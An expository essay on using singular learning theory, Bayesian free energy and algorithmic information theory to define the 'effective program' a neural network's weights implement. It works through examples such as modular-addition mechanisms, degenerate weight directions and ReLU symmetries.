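# Defining the effective program of a neural network with singular learning theory

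## Background on neural networks, programs and Bayesian learning

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training tunes until the function does some task well. Networks with the same architecture (wiring plan) have the same number of weights, but some seem to compute something far simpler than others. A network's effective program, if it has one, is this simpler mechanism that the weights implement, as distinct from both the list of weights and the input-output function. Singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's Bayesian theory of models with redundant parameters, offers a way to measure how simple the mechanism is.

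Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, cites a finding by Zhang and colleagues that large networks can reach zero error on their training data even when the labels are pure noise. Noise has no pattern, so a network that fits a million random yes-or-no labels must hold about a million bits about them in its weights. The same architecture can also fit a million labels that follow a one-line rule. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, write that memorising the data uses a relatively large fraction of the weights, while a general solution uses only a small number, even though both can have the same training error.

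### Weights and loss

Neural networks consist of layers. A layer takes a vector $x$, computes $Wx+b$, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to each coordinate of the result. The entries of $W$ and $b$ are weights, and each coordinate of the layer's output is a neuron. For example, a small network might have two inputs, one layer of three neurons, and a single output that is a weighted sum of the three neurons plus an offset. This network has 13 weights: six in $W$, three in $b$, three in the output sum, and the final offset. Each choice of weights $w$ is a point in a 13-dimensional space, and the parameter-function map, $w \mapsto f_w$, sends that point to the function the network computes.

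If the three outgoing weights are zero, the network returns the same constant for every input, and nine of its 13 weights no longer affect the output. Describing this function takes only one number, although specifying the network still takes 13.

Statisticians treat a network with weights $w$ as a probability distribution $p(x \mid w)$ over data. A language model has this form because it outputs a probability for every possible next fragment of text. A network that outputs a plain number also has this form if the number is treated as the centre of a bell curve of fixed width. The log loss of weights $w$ on an observation $x$ is $-\log p(x \mid w)$, which for the bell curve equals the squared error up to scale and a constant. (Logarithms are natural except where the unit is bits; one bit is $\log 2 \approx 0.693$ natural units.) The log loss is 0.105 on an observation to which the model gave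 probability 0.9, 0.693 at probability 0.5, and 4.605 at probability 0.01.

There are two ways to average this loss, and the distinction matters a good deal later. The empirical loss is the average over the $n$ examples in hand,

$$L_n(w) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \log p(x_i \mid w),$$

and gradient descent, the standard training method, lowers it by repeated small steps against its slope. The population loss $L(w) = -\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(X \mid w)]$ is the average over fresh data from the true distribution $q$. Nobody can compute it in practice, because nobody knows $q$. But it is a fixed landscape over weight space, whereas the empirical loss shifts with every new sample, and it is the landscape whose geometry singular learning theory studies.

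Even a perfect model has some population loss if the data are random. The excess over that floor is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the truth to the model:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p_w) = \sum_x q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x \mid w)}.$$

The lowest possible population loss is the entropy of $q$. For a coin that lands heads three times in four, the entropy is 0.562 per flip. A model that treats this coin as fair has a population loss of 0.693, and the difference, 0.131, is its KL divergence from the truth. The divergence is zero exactly when the model and the truth agree, and the truth is called "realisable" if some setting of the weights achieves this. Many of the cleanest theorems assume realisability, which presumably fails for real networks on real data.

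### Prior, posterior, evidence and free energy

Ordinary training ends with one setting of the weights. Bayesian learning keeps all of them and adjusts how much probability each one carries. It starts from a prior, a probability density $\varphi(w)$ over weights chosen before any data arrive. After $n$ observations, Bayes' rule gives the posterior,

$$p(w \mid x_1,\dots,x_n) = \frac{\varphi(w)\prod_i p(x_i \mid w)}{Z_n} = \frac{\varphi(w)\,e^{-nL_n(w)}}{Z_n},$$

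so weights with lower empirical loss gain probability at the expense of the rest. The number that makes the posterior add up to one is the evidence,

$$Z_n = \int \varphi(w)\,e^{-nL_n(w)}\,dw.$$

The evidence $Z_n$ is the probability of the data averaged over the prior. Its negative logarithm, $F_n = -\log Z_n$, is called the free energy, a term from physics. Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, matches the evidence to the partition function in physics and the total log loss to an energy. Watanabe also notes that information theory calls the free energy the "Bayesian code length", which is the more useful name here.

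A coin shows how the evidence behaves. Suppose ten flips give seven heads and three tails, in some particular order, and compare two models. In one the coin is fair and there is nothing to learn; the evidence is $2^{-10} \approx 0.00098$ and the free energy 6.93. The other model has a single parameter $w$, the chance of heads, with a uniform prior between 0 and 1. Its best setting, $w = 0.7$, gives the data a probability of 0.0022, more than twice the fair coin's figure. But the evidence is an average over every $w$, including the many that fit badly:

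$$Z_{10} = \int_0^1 w^7(1-w)^3\,dw = \frac{1}{1320} \approx 0.00076.$$

The adjustable model's free energy is therefore 7.19, slightly worse than the fair coin's. With nine heads and one tail, the integral is $1/110$ and the adjustable model's free energy falls to 4.70, much better than the fair coin's.

The density over $w$ was 1 everywhere before the data. After the seven-heads data, it is about 2.9 at $w = 0.7$, 1.3 at $w = 0.5$ and 0.0001 at $w = 0.1$. The total log loss at the best setting is 6.11, which is 1.08 less than the free energy. The free energy is higher because $w$ was not known in advance, and the size of the gap depends on how much of the prior probability is on settings that fit nearly as well as the best one. As the number of data points $n$ increases, the gap grows roughly as $\lambda \log n$, where $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient.

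Free energy is also a running total of prediction errors. The posterior-averaged probability of the next observation equals $Z_{n+1}/Z_n$, as Watanabe notes, so each new observation adds exactly its own log loss to the free energy. In the coin example, an eighth head on the eleventh flip would reduce the evidence from $1/1320$ to $1/1980$. The ratio, $2/3$, is the probability of heads that the adjustable model assigned to that flip. A model with low free energy would have predicted the data well, one observation at a time, using only the earlier observations.

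### Singular learning theory

Textbook statistics assumes that different parameters give different distributions and that the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sharply the distribution changes as the parameters move in each direction, is invertible everywhere. A model that meets both conditions is regular, and with enough data its posterior settles into a narrow bell curve around one best parameter. A model that breaks either condition is singular. Neural networks are singular, as the toy network with nine idle weights shows. Watanabe developed singular learning theory with students and collaborators to cover such models, and describes the main achievement as finding algebro-geometric structures in statistical learning theory. The work goes back at least to 1999, when Watanabe's *Algebraic Analysis for Non-regular Learning Machines* treated the best parameters of layered models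 as a set with singularities, such as points where several branches cross, rather than as a single isolated point. In May 2024 Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who has done much to bring the theory to deep learning, told Filan in the interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* that its assumptions are weak enough to yield non-trivial statements about neural networks. However, its theorems concern Bayesian learning, and Levine considers their bearing on gradient descent a central open question.

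### Code lengths

Probability and description length are two ways of writing the same quantity. A prefix-free code is a set of codewords none of which is the beginning of another, so a receiver can tell where each one ends without a separator. If a machine emits A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each, the codewords 0, 10 and 11 encode these outputs in 1, 2 and 2 bits. In general, an outcome of probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. When that is not a whole number, the sender has to round up, but if a long message is coded as one block, rounding adds less than one bit to the whole message.

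The rule also works in reverse. By the Kraft-McMillan theorem, which Urdshals and colleagues cite, every prefix-free code defines a probability distribution in which a codeword of length $\ell$ has probability $2^{-\ell}$. (The probabilities may add up to less than one if the code leaves some possible codewords unused.) Choosing a code therefore means choosing a set of expectations, even unintentionally. If those expectations are wrong, the code is longer than necessary on average, and the excess per observation is the KL divergence. For the coin that lands heads three times in four, the best possible code averages 0.811 bits per flip and a code designed for a fair coin uses 1 bit. The difference of 0.189 bits equals the 0.131 nats from above.

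A network with low log loss compresses its data well, provided the receiver already has the network. Otherwise, the sender must transmit the network too. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) describes the simplest scheme for this, the two-part code, in which the sender transmits the weights, then the data in a code based on those weights, and chooses the weights that make the total message shortest. The paper also points out a difficulty with this scheme. Weights are real numbers, so the sender must round them to some precision, and the choice of precision affects the balance between the two parts of the message.

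### Turing machines and shortest programs

Log loss and evidence score data under a model fixed in advance. Defining the shortest description of any kind requires a general notion of a program, and the standard one is Alan Turing's from 1936. A Turing machine has a finite number of internal states and a tape divided into squares, each holding one symbol. At every step, the current state and the symbol under the machine's head determine, through a fixed table of rules, which symbol it writes, which way it moves and which state comes next.

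The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* describes a four-rule machine that prints 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on for ever. In state 1 it prints 0, moves right and goes to state 2; in state 2 it prints 1, moves right and goes back to state 1. Each state has one rule for reading a 0 and another for reading a 1. But the machine starts on a blank tape (all 0s) and always moves onto fresh squares, so it never reads a 1 and never uses two of its rules. Changing those two rules in any way would leave the output the same, much as with the nine idle weights.

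Turing also described a universal machine, which takes the rule table of any other machine as input and imitates that machine step by step. Here, a program is a finite string of bits for one fixed universal machine. Most computer scientists accept the Church-Turing thesis, which says that Turing machines can compute anything computable. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the thesis concerns what a machine computes and leaves open how it does so. An effective program is supposed to capture how the machine computes.

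The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ of a string $x$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ and stops. A string of a million alternating 0s and 1s has very low complexity, since a short loop prints it. A string of a million fair coin flips almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits, because there are far fewer short programs than strings of that length. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself.

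Two features of this definition cause trouble for anyone who would like to apply it to a trained network. One is that $K$ depends on the choice of universal machine. If $U$ and $V$ are both universal, then a program for $V$ runs on $U$ once a translator precedes it, and so

$$|K_U(x) - K_V(x)| \le c,$$

where the constant $c$ depends on the two machines and never on $x$. For very long strings the constant hardly matters. For a short string it can swamp everything else, and a claim that one particular short string is simpler than another may simply reverse on a different machine.

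The other is that no program computes $K$. Suppose one did. Then a slightly longer program could go through all strings in order, compute the complexity of each, and print the first one with complexity above a billion bits. That program would be far shorter than a billion bits, yet it would print a string that no program that short can print, which is a contradiction. We can still find upper bounds, since $K(x)$ is no greater than the length of any program that prints $x$. It is hard to show that no shorter program prints $x$, because some shorter programs run forever and no general method identifies all of them.

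In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff turned the preference for short programs into a method of prediction. Feed a universal machine with random bits, one coin flip per bit, and ask how likely it is that the output begins with a given string $z$. Any particular program of length $\ell$ turns up at the start of the random tape with probability $2^{-\ell}$, so the answer is a sum over programs. In the notation of Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, apart from the letter $s$ for a program,

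$$M(z) = \sum_{s\,:\,U(s) = z*} 2^{-\ell(s)},$$

where the condition under the sum picks out the programs whose output begins with $z$, each one counted only up to the last bit the machine has read when it finishes writing $z$. This is the Solomonoff distribution. A 20-bit program contributes about a millionth to the sum, and a 30-bit program about a thousandth of that.

Solomonoff induction predicts the next bit from the ratio of two such sums, giving a 1 after $z$ the probability $M(z1)/M(z)$. Programs inconsistent with the data drop out, and the rest keep their prior weights. Troiani and Murfet connect the method with Occam's razor (prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits) and Epicurus' principle (discard no hypothesis that fits). Like Kolmogorov complexity, $M$ is uncomputable. It has the same form as the Bayesian evidence, an average over explanations according to their prior probability,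 but with programs in place of network weights. Troiani and Murfet use this similarity to bound $-\log M$ in terms of the learning coefficient.

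## What an effective program is and why it is hard to define

Solomonoff's sum is over programs, but a neural network is given as a list of weights, with no program specified. Zach Furman, a researcher in singular learning theory, addressed this mismatch in a January 2026 post called *Deep learning as program synthesis*. Furman hypothesizes that deep learning works because training is in effect a search for simple programs that explain the data. Furman concedes that this hypothesis needs a precise account of what a program is in a space of continuous weights, and that no such account exists yet.

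### Weights, program and function

In a reply to a reader, Furman distinguishes three layers, in which the weights determine an effective program and the effective program determines a function. Furman compares this to a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip with a grid of generic logic blocks that an engineer turns into a particular circuit by loading a configuration file. Every configuration file for a given chip has the same length, whether it produces a processor that uses nearly the whole grid or a single adder that leaves most of the blocks idle, so the file's length does not indicate how complex the circuit is. For a network, the architecture is the grid and the weights are the configuration.

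Computer scientists have a similar picture of ordinary software. Yanofsky (2010), in *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, puts programs at the top, computable functions at the bottom and algorithms in between. Students asked to program mergesort will write many different programs for one algorithm, and mergesort and quicksort are two algorithms for one function. Yanofsky defines an algorithm as a set of programs that are "essentially" the same, much as a fraction is a set of pairs such as 3/5 and 6/10. A rule determines when two fractions are equal, but Yanofsky calls the decision about programs subjective and expects other people to group programs differently.

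### Pieces with few inputs

Furman's working definition of a program is a solution built from simple pieces that each operate on only a few inputs. The standard models of computation all have this feature. A Turing machine's rule reads one square of the tape at a time, and a logic gate takes two or three bits. Complicated behaviour comes from how the pieces combine.

The limit on inputs matters because without it any function would be a program with one piece. For example, adding two numbers modulo 113 means keeping only the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. Each number fits in 7 bits, so a single piece that took all 14 input bits would need a table with $2^{14} = 16{,}384$ rows, which would just list the answers. A circuit of two-input gates, whose tables have four rows each, can do the same job with about a hundred gates. It adds the numbers digit by digit, subtracts 113 from the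 sum, and keeps whichever of the two results is between 0 and 112.

Furman's post describes Boolean circuits, which consist of such gates, as a universal model of computation, but a commenter pointed out that this is not quite right because each circuit accepts inputs of only one length. Furman agreed that the correct notion is a family of circuits, one for each input length, produced by a common rule, and that this notion presupposes a Turing machine. The correction probably matters little here, since many networks also have a fixed number of inputs.

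A bigger problem is that the definition is too broad. An engineer could also build the list of answers out of two-input gates, though it would take far more of them. Every network, whatever its weights, also consists of additions and multiplications of two numbers. Furman grants that this structure is trivial. The claim is that training creates a further structure inside it, but the definition gives no way to find that structure's pieces.

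The parts of an effective program need not be neurons. Furman adapts a thought experiment in which neuroscientists study the microprocessor of an old games console by probing and destroying single transistors. One transistor might help keep the score, draw a figure and play a sound. Studied one transistor at a time, the chip would look like a mess, even though it runs a program.

### Two ways to add modulo 113

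Addition modulo 113 is also Furman's main example of a function with two programs. A small transformer (the architecture behind language models) that trains on about 30% of the $113^2 = 12{,}769$ possible input pairs first gets those pairs right while doing no better than chance on the rest. Much later, its accuracy on the unseen pairs jumps to nearly 100%. In the early phase the network presumably stores answers in something like a lookup table, but by the end it computes them using trigonometry.

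It places each number $a$ on a circle at the angle $2\pi k a/113$, where $k$ is a whole number called a frequency. It then combines the coordinates of the two inputs using the formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum, and gives each candidate answer $c$ a score of

$$\cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{113}.$$

The score is 1 if $c$ is the right answer. With $k=1$, an answer that is off by one still scores 0.998, so a single frequency separates right from wrong rather poorly. With $k=40$, the same wrong answer scores $-0.608$. The network adds up the scores from several frequencies, and only the right answer scores 1 at all of them. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) credits Nanda and colleagues with discovering this method. They found between three and eight frequencies in use.

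A complete lookup table would hold 12,769 answers of about 6.8 bits each, or roughly 87,000 bits. (Half of that is enough if the table uses the fact that $a+b=b+a$.) A network that stored the complete table would compute the same function as the trigonometric network. The memorising network in the experiment computes a different function, because it stores only the training pairs and gets most of the others wrong. But nothing rules out a network that stores the complete table, and Furman thinks it would clearly have a different program from the trigonometric network.

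There are also two mechanisms for this kind of task that training really does produce. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two slightly different transformers on addition modulo 59. One used the method above, which they call Clock. The other used a method they call Pizza, which also starts by placing the numbers on a circle but then takes the average of the two points. That average lies on a line through the centre at half the sum of the two angles, and it is closer to the centre the further apart the two points are. With $w = 2\pi k/59$, the resulting score for answer $c$ is

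$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big),$$

which is the Clock score multiplied by a factor that depends on $a-b$. When the two inputs are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, the factor is close to zero and the network can hardly tell the candidate answers apart. Using several circles makes up for this. When the researchers left the Pizza network only one circle, it got 32.8% of all pairs right, and with three circles it got 91.4%.

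Zhong and colleagues could tell the mechanisms apart partly because the extra factor affects the outputs. They measured how much the right answer's score depends on $a-b$, using a scale from 0 to 1 on which higher values mean less dependence. The value was 0.17 for the Pizza network and 0.85 for the Clock network. The two networks therefore pick the same answers with different confidence, so they compute different functions from inputs to probabilities. That makes Clock and Pizza a less clean example of "same function, different program" than the imaginary network with the complete table.

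Clock and Pizza may be the same program. McCracken and colleagues argue that both carry out one abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which can be used to recover a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, the neurons with a given frequency respond to a set of roughly equivalent answers, and the right answer is the one that belongs to the sets for all frequencies. McCracken and colleagues found that this description fits both transformers and simpler networks, with one to four layers. They compare Clock and Pizza to two versions of a textbook search algorithm, one that keeps its waiting list in a linked list and one that keeps it in a queue.

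Both papers may well be right, since they describe the networks at different levels of detail. If so, we have to choose a level before we can ask for *the* effective program of a network.

### Is the middle layer necessary?

Artemy, a commenter on the post, doubted that we need the concept of an effective program, because a network's weights and a short interpreter already form a program that a universal machine can run. All networks of one architecture are then programs of the same length, but they vary in how simple a function they compute. Artemy thought that generalisation is also a property of the function. A complete lookup table and a trigonometric network give the same output for every input, so they generalise equally well.

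Furman replied that one cannot talk about simple functions without talking about programs, because a simple function is by definition one that some short program computes. This definition ranges over all possible programs, but gradient descent has access only to the current weights and their immediate surroundings. Two sets of weights that compute the same function can have very different surroundings.

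Two settings of a network's weights can compute the same function but learn at different rates. Suppose a network with two weights computes $f(x) = abx$, the correct function is $2x$, and the loss is $\tfrac12(ab-2)^2$. The settings $(a,b) = (1,1)$ and $(10,\,0.1)$ both compute $f(x)=x$, so they have the same loss. Gradient descent changes $a$ in proportion to $b$ and $b$ in proportion to $a$. One step of size 0.01 takes $(1,1)$ to $(1.01,\,1.01)$, which computes $1.0201x$. A step of the same size takes $(10,\,0.1)$ to $(10.001,\,0.2)$, which computes $2.0002x$, almost exactly the correct function.

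So Furman is right that the function alone does not determine what happens in training, but the example does not quite show that programs are the right replacement. Few people would say that $(1,1)$ and $(10,\,0.1)$ are different programs, since both multiply the input by two numbers in turn. Training depends on finer details of the weights than any sensible notion of a program would record. For Furman's argument to work, some of the detail in the weights, the part that deserves the name "program", must systematically influence where training ends up.

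Artemy's point about generalisation holds for two finished networks that agree on every input. Furman answered that generalisation is a property of a whole learning setup. Many functions fit the 30% of pairs in the training set, and the implementation can affect which one the network learns. Artemy then proposed a version of Solomonoff's idea for networks, in which each function counts in proportion to the probability that random weights compute it. Furman guessed that this might be about 80% of the explanation. Some of the rest involves functions, such as pseudorandom ones, that gradient descent will practically never find even though weights that compute them exist.

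### Three measures of size that fail

The most obvious measure of a network's size is its number of weights, but the architecture fixes that number regardless of what the network has learned. Counting only the weights that affect the output is better, but that count depends on the coordinates used for the weights. Suppose a network computes $f(x) = (w_1 + w_2)x$. Changing either weight changes the output, so the count is two. In the coordinates $u = w_1 + w_2$ and $v = w_1 - w_2$, the network computes $f(x) = ux$, and the count is one. A better count would include only the independent directions in weight space that affect the output. *Simple versus Short*, a post on singular learning theory, explains that this effective number of parameters matches the theory's measure of complexity, the learning coefficient, when a model is regular or only "minimally singular".

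File size has the same defect as the number of weights, since it is that number times the bits per weight. A compression program such as zip would help only a little, because it shortens files that contain visible patterns, such as long runs of zeros. Idle weights can have any values, and they usually keep the random-looking ones training left them with. If nine of 13 weights are idle and each weight takes 32 bits, then 288 of the file's 416 bits are noise that zip cannot remove, even though the function does not depend on them.

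*From SLT to AIT* considers a universal machine whose programs all have the same length and are equally probable, and finds that simple programs are still exponentially favoured. To see why, suppose that a 20-bit program works no matter what the other 80 bits of a 100-bit file contain. Then $2^{80}$ of the $2^{100}$ possible files implement it, a share of $2^{-20}$, which is the same weight that Solomonoff gave it for being short. The number of files that implement a program therefore indicates how simple it is, even when all files have the same length.

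The Kolmogorov complexity of a function has the advantage of ignoring idle weights and file formats, but it also doesn't depend on how a network computes the function. In an ordinary programming language, `(a+b)%113` takes nine characters, or 72 bits. The function's complexity is therefore low, and it is the same for the trigonometric network as for a network that stores 87,000 bits of answers. No program computes Kolmogorov complexity, so we couldn't find its value for most networks anyway.

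### Why there is no obvious boundary

Even with a good measure of size, we would not know *which* program a network has. Furman argues that we cannot find out by dividing weight space into regions where all the weights in a region implement the same program.

The argument assumes that programs are discrete. Replacing a plus sign with a minus sign produces a different program, and there is nothing halfway between the two. Weights, however, are continuous, so one can always move gradually from weights that implement program A to weights that implement program B. The network's outputs also change gradually along the way, because they are a continuous function of the weights. If A contains a subroutine that B lacks, the subroutine must disappear somewhere on the path, but nothing in the network's behaviour marks the point. Any boundary between A and B therefore looks arbitrary.

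One can make the case even stronger. Imagine a wide network that contains two separate halves. One half looks up the sum of two numbers modulo 113 in a complete table, and the other works it out by trigonometry. Suppose that both halves produce identical scores, and that the network's output is

$$(1-t)\times\text{table} + t\times\text{trigonometry}.$$

As $t$ goes from 0 to 1, the output does not change, but the network goes from using only the table to using only trigonometry. We cannot find where this change happened by any experiment on the outputs.

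The argument shows that the outputs do not supply a sharp boundary, so if there is one, it must come from somewhere else. It does not prove that sharp boundaries are impossible, since continuous things often have discrete properties in mathematics. For example, the equation $x^2 + c = 0$ has two real solutions if $c$ is negative, one if $c$ is zero and none if $c$ is positive, and no one had to choose where the number changes. The argument also assumes that the program is something more than the function, so a smooth change in the function does not by itself show that the program changes smoothly.

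In practice, researchers choose where to draw the line between mechanisms. Zhong and colleagues describe values from 0 to 0.4 on their scale as typical of Pizza and values from 0.4 to 1 as typical of Clock. They also report sharp transitions between the two as they varied the network's width and the strength of its attention (the part of a transformer that combines information from different inputs). They fixed both settings before training each network, so the transitions show how the settings affect which mechanism training produces. This does not establish that a sharp line separates the mechanisms in weight space.

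### Which assumption to give up

The same problem comes up for ordinary discrete programs, so rejecting the assumption that weights are continuous does not remove it. That assumption looks the easiest to reject because, as Artemy pointed out, computers store weights with finite precision, so a real machine has only finitely many settings. *When are two algorithms the same?* (Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich, 2008) describes how Blass puts exam papers in alphabetical order. He divides them into small stacks, sorts each stack by inserting the papers one at a time, then merges the stacks in pairs. With 64 papers, this is insertion sort if they are all in one stack and mergesort if each paper is its own stack. The stacks can also have 32, 16, 8, 4 or 2 papers, and it is hard to believe that choosing stacks of 4 rather than 2 makes for a different algorithm. But if halving the stack size never changes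 the algorithm, insertion sort and mergesort are the same algorithm.

Blass and colleagues conclude that no precise relation captures what people mean by "the same algorithm", and they think the answer depends on one's purpose. Two programs that differ only in how much memory they use may count as the same algorithm on a large computer and as different ones on a phone. This makes it much less likely that we can find one correct division of weight space, because the difficulty comes from the idea of "the same algorithm" rather than from the weights.

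A narrower definition, limited to a single network architecture, might still be feasible. *On algorithmic equivalence of instruction sequences for computing bit string functions* (2014) defines when two programs express the same algorithm, but only for simple lists of instructions that turn a fixed number of bits into another fixed number of bits. A comparable definition for networks would still have to account for chains of small steps like the one from insertion sort to mergesort.

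A more radical option is to measure how far apart two programs are instead of asking whether they are the same. *When are two algorithms the same?* (2025), which shares its title with the paper by Blass and colleagues, defines a distance between programs that compute the same function, based on chains of transformations that leave the function unchanged. Insertion sort and mergesort could then be far apart even if every step between them is short. The proposal concerns programs written as discrete code, so anyone applying it to networks would first have to decide how to translate weights into code, which might be as hard as the original problem.

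Furman instead favours keeping programs discrete but giving up the idea that each one occupies a *region*. Special sets of lower dimension would mark the programs, as the single point $c=0$ does among the equations $x^2+c=0$. The special points are the degenerate ones, where the weights can move in some direction without changing the outputs to first order. Dead neurons, which never respond to any input, are one familiar cause of degeneracy.

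The network with two halves shows how this could work. At exactly $t=0$, the trigonometric half has no effect on the output, so its weights can change freely. At exactly $t=1$, the table has no effect, so its weights can change freely instead. For $t$ between 0 and 1, both halves contribute. The sharp boundaries between these three cases come from the geometry of weight space, not from anyone's choice.

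Shewchuk and Bhattacharya (2026), in *The Hierarchy of Manifolds in a Stratification*, worked out a division of this kind for linear networks, which have no nonlinear function between their layers. They take all the weights that compute a given linear function and divide them into pieces called strata, each with its own pattern of information flow through the network. For example, the two-weight network $f(x)=abx$ computes $f(x)=0$ whenever $a$ or $b$ is zero. On a graph, these weights form two lines that cross at the origin. If only $a$ is zero, the signal stops at the first layer. If only $b$ is zero, it stops at the second. At the origin, both layers block it. The function is the same in all three cases but the strata are different, and a definition of an effective program needs to make this kind of distinction. But linear networks can compute only linear functions, and none of the programs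 that interest Furman are linear.

The same idea appears in earlier work on Turing machines. *Geometry of Program Synthesis* (2021), by Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge, describes programs as singularities of analytic functions. Furman credits Murfet and his students with much of the thinking behind the post.

The weakness of special sets is that they have lower dimension and therefore no volume, so weights that end up close to one will almost never be exactly on it. In the network with two halves, $t = 0.000000001$ counts as a mixture of two programs, although the trigonometric half contributes only a billionth of the output. We would ordinarily say that this network uses the table. To match that description, the definition would have to treat "almost zero" as zero. Someone would then have to choose a tolerance, which is again an arbitrary boundary, although it now surrounds a set that is special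 for a reason.

Furman has not published a definition that avoids this problem. When a reader asked for a version of the post for people who know algebraic geometry, Furman replied that this was the original plan but that it was still unwritten. In *Programs as Singularities*, Murfet and Troiani (2025, last revised September 2026) likewise write that there is no general formal definition of a program's internal structure. They instead collect examples in which the geometry reflects a structure that programmers would recognise.

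### Tests for a definition

A successful definition of the effective program would have to pass at least five tests.

1. It separates mechanisms that compute the same function, such as the complete table and the trigonometric method. Kolmogorov complexity of the function fails here.
2. It ignores idle weights. The number of weights and the size of the file both fail.
3. It survives continuous change. Either its verdicts change gradually as the weights do, or they jump only at places that the geometry singles out. Regions with hand-drawn borders fail.
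4. It does not depend on arbitrary coordinates. Renumbering the neurons, or replacing two weights by their sum and difference, makes no difference to it.
5. It gives the program a size, and this size has some bearing on how well the network generalises.

There may be no definition that meets all these demands. Artemy's objection is that separating mechanisms can conflict with giving a program a size that matters to generalisation. If the table and the trigonometric method differ in size but give identical answers, size cannot predict how well a finished network generalises. It could only help predict which solution a learner reaches from limited data.

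Independence from coordinates also has limits. Murfet and Troiani think it is probably unreasonable to expect every program to have one natural geometry, because the geometry depends on the universal machine that runs the program. They give the example of a machine that recognises one particular program and looks up the result of part of it in a table instead of running that part. The geometry on that machine will not reflect the structure of the skipped part. For a neural network, the architecture plays the role of the machine, and it is at least fixed before training starts. So a definition of the effective program might reasonably depend on the architecture, as long as it does not depend on how one labels the weights.

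When a network changes continuously, it is much easier to define the size of its program than to define which program it is running. In the network with two halves, it is hard to say at what value of $t$ the trigonometric method becomes part of the program. But we can measure size by the number of bits needed to specify the weights well enough to keep the outputs within a given tolerance. When $t$ is tiny, the weights in the trigonometric half hardly affect the outputs, so a very rough description of them is enough. As $t$ grows, these weights must be specified more precisely, and the number of bits rises gradually.

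## How different weights can give the same function

A network's weights can often move in some direction with little or no effect on its outputs. In the two-weight network $f(x)=abx$, doubling $a$ and halving $b$ does not change the function.

### Degenerate directions and the Fisher information matrix

A direction $v$ in weight space is degenerate at the weights $w$ if

$$\left.\frac{d}{dt}\, f_{w+tv}(x)\right|_{t=0} = 0 \quad \text{for every input } x.$$

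This definition, which Furman gives in a footnote to *Deep learning as program synthesis*, requires only that the outputs stay the same to first order. At $a=b=1$, for example, raising $a$ and lowering $b$ by the same amount $t$ changes their product from 1 to $(1+t)(1-t) = 1-t^2$. With $t=0.1$, the product falls by 0.01, while raising $a$ alone by 0.1 increases it by 0.1. To keep the function exactly the same, the weights have to follow the curve $ab=1$.

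The Fisher information matrix detects these directions statistically. Its entries are

$$I_{ij}(w) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial w_i}\,\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial w_j}\right],$$

where the average is over inputs from the data and outputs from the model. If the network's output is the centre of a bell curve with variance 1, each entry reduces to the average of $\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_j}$ over inputs. It follows that $v^\top I(w)\,v$ is the average squared rate at which the output changes along $v$. This is zero exactly when $v$ is degenerate on the inputs that the data contain, so the matrix is invertible exactly when there are no such directions. At weights that match the truth, as *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks* explains, the Fisher matrix is also the matrix of second derivatives of the KL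 divergence. A degenerate direction there is one in which the loss has no curvature.

### A regular model and a singular one

Linear regression with one input, $f(x) = w_1x + w_2$, meets both conditions for a regular model. Two lines are the same only if they have the same slope and the same offset, so different parameters give different distributions. The derivatives of $f$ with respect to the two parameters are $x$ and 1, so

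$$I = \begin{pmatrix} \mathbb{E}[x^2] & \mathbb{E}[x] \\ \mathbb{E}[x] & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \det I = \mathbb{E}[x^2]-\mathbb{E}[x]^2.$$

The determinant is the variance of the inputs, which is positive as long as the data contain at least two different values of $x$.

For $f(x)=abx$ the derivatives are $bx$ and $ax$, which are multiples of each other:

$$I = \mathbb{E}[x^2]\begin{pmatrix} b^2 & ab \\ ab & a^2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \det I = 0.$$

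The matrix is therefore not invertible anywhere, and the model fails both conditions. For most values of $a$ and $b$, one direction is degenerate and the other changes the function. At $a=b=0$, the whole matrix is zero and every direction is degenerate.

Moving both weights by $t$ from the origin changes the function to $t^2x$, so the network does not have zero effective parameters there. *DSLT 1* rejects a count of zero as nonsensical in a similar case. Counting degenerate directions is a reasonable guide to size only when the weights can keep moving in those directions without changing the function. The learning coefficient, $\lambda$, also measures size in cases like the origin.

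### Symmetries that every setting has

Some redundancy comes from the network's architecture. Many networks use the ReLU nonlinearity, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. In *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023) distinguish between two symmetries that exist for every setting of such a network's weights and "hidden" symmetries that exist only for some settings.

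Every neural network has a reordering symmetry: swapping neurons within a layer, along with their weights, leaves the function unchanged. Three neurons can be ordered in six ways, so there are usually six separate points in weight space with the same function. Because these points are separate, reordering makes the model singular without producing a degenerate direction.

The other is rescaling between layers. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and offset by a positive number, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number, changes nothing:

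$$3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1) = 1.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(4x-2).$$

Rescaling gives one degenerate direction per neuron, which is enough to make the Fisher matrix of a ReLU network degenerate at all nontrivial weights, as Wei, Murfet and colleagues note in *Deep Learning Is Singular, and That's Good*. If the neurons in the 13-weight network with two inputs and three neurons are ReLUs, rescaling accounts for three directions, so at most ten independent directions can change the function.

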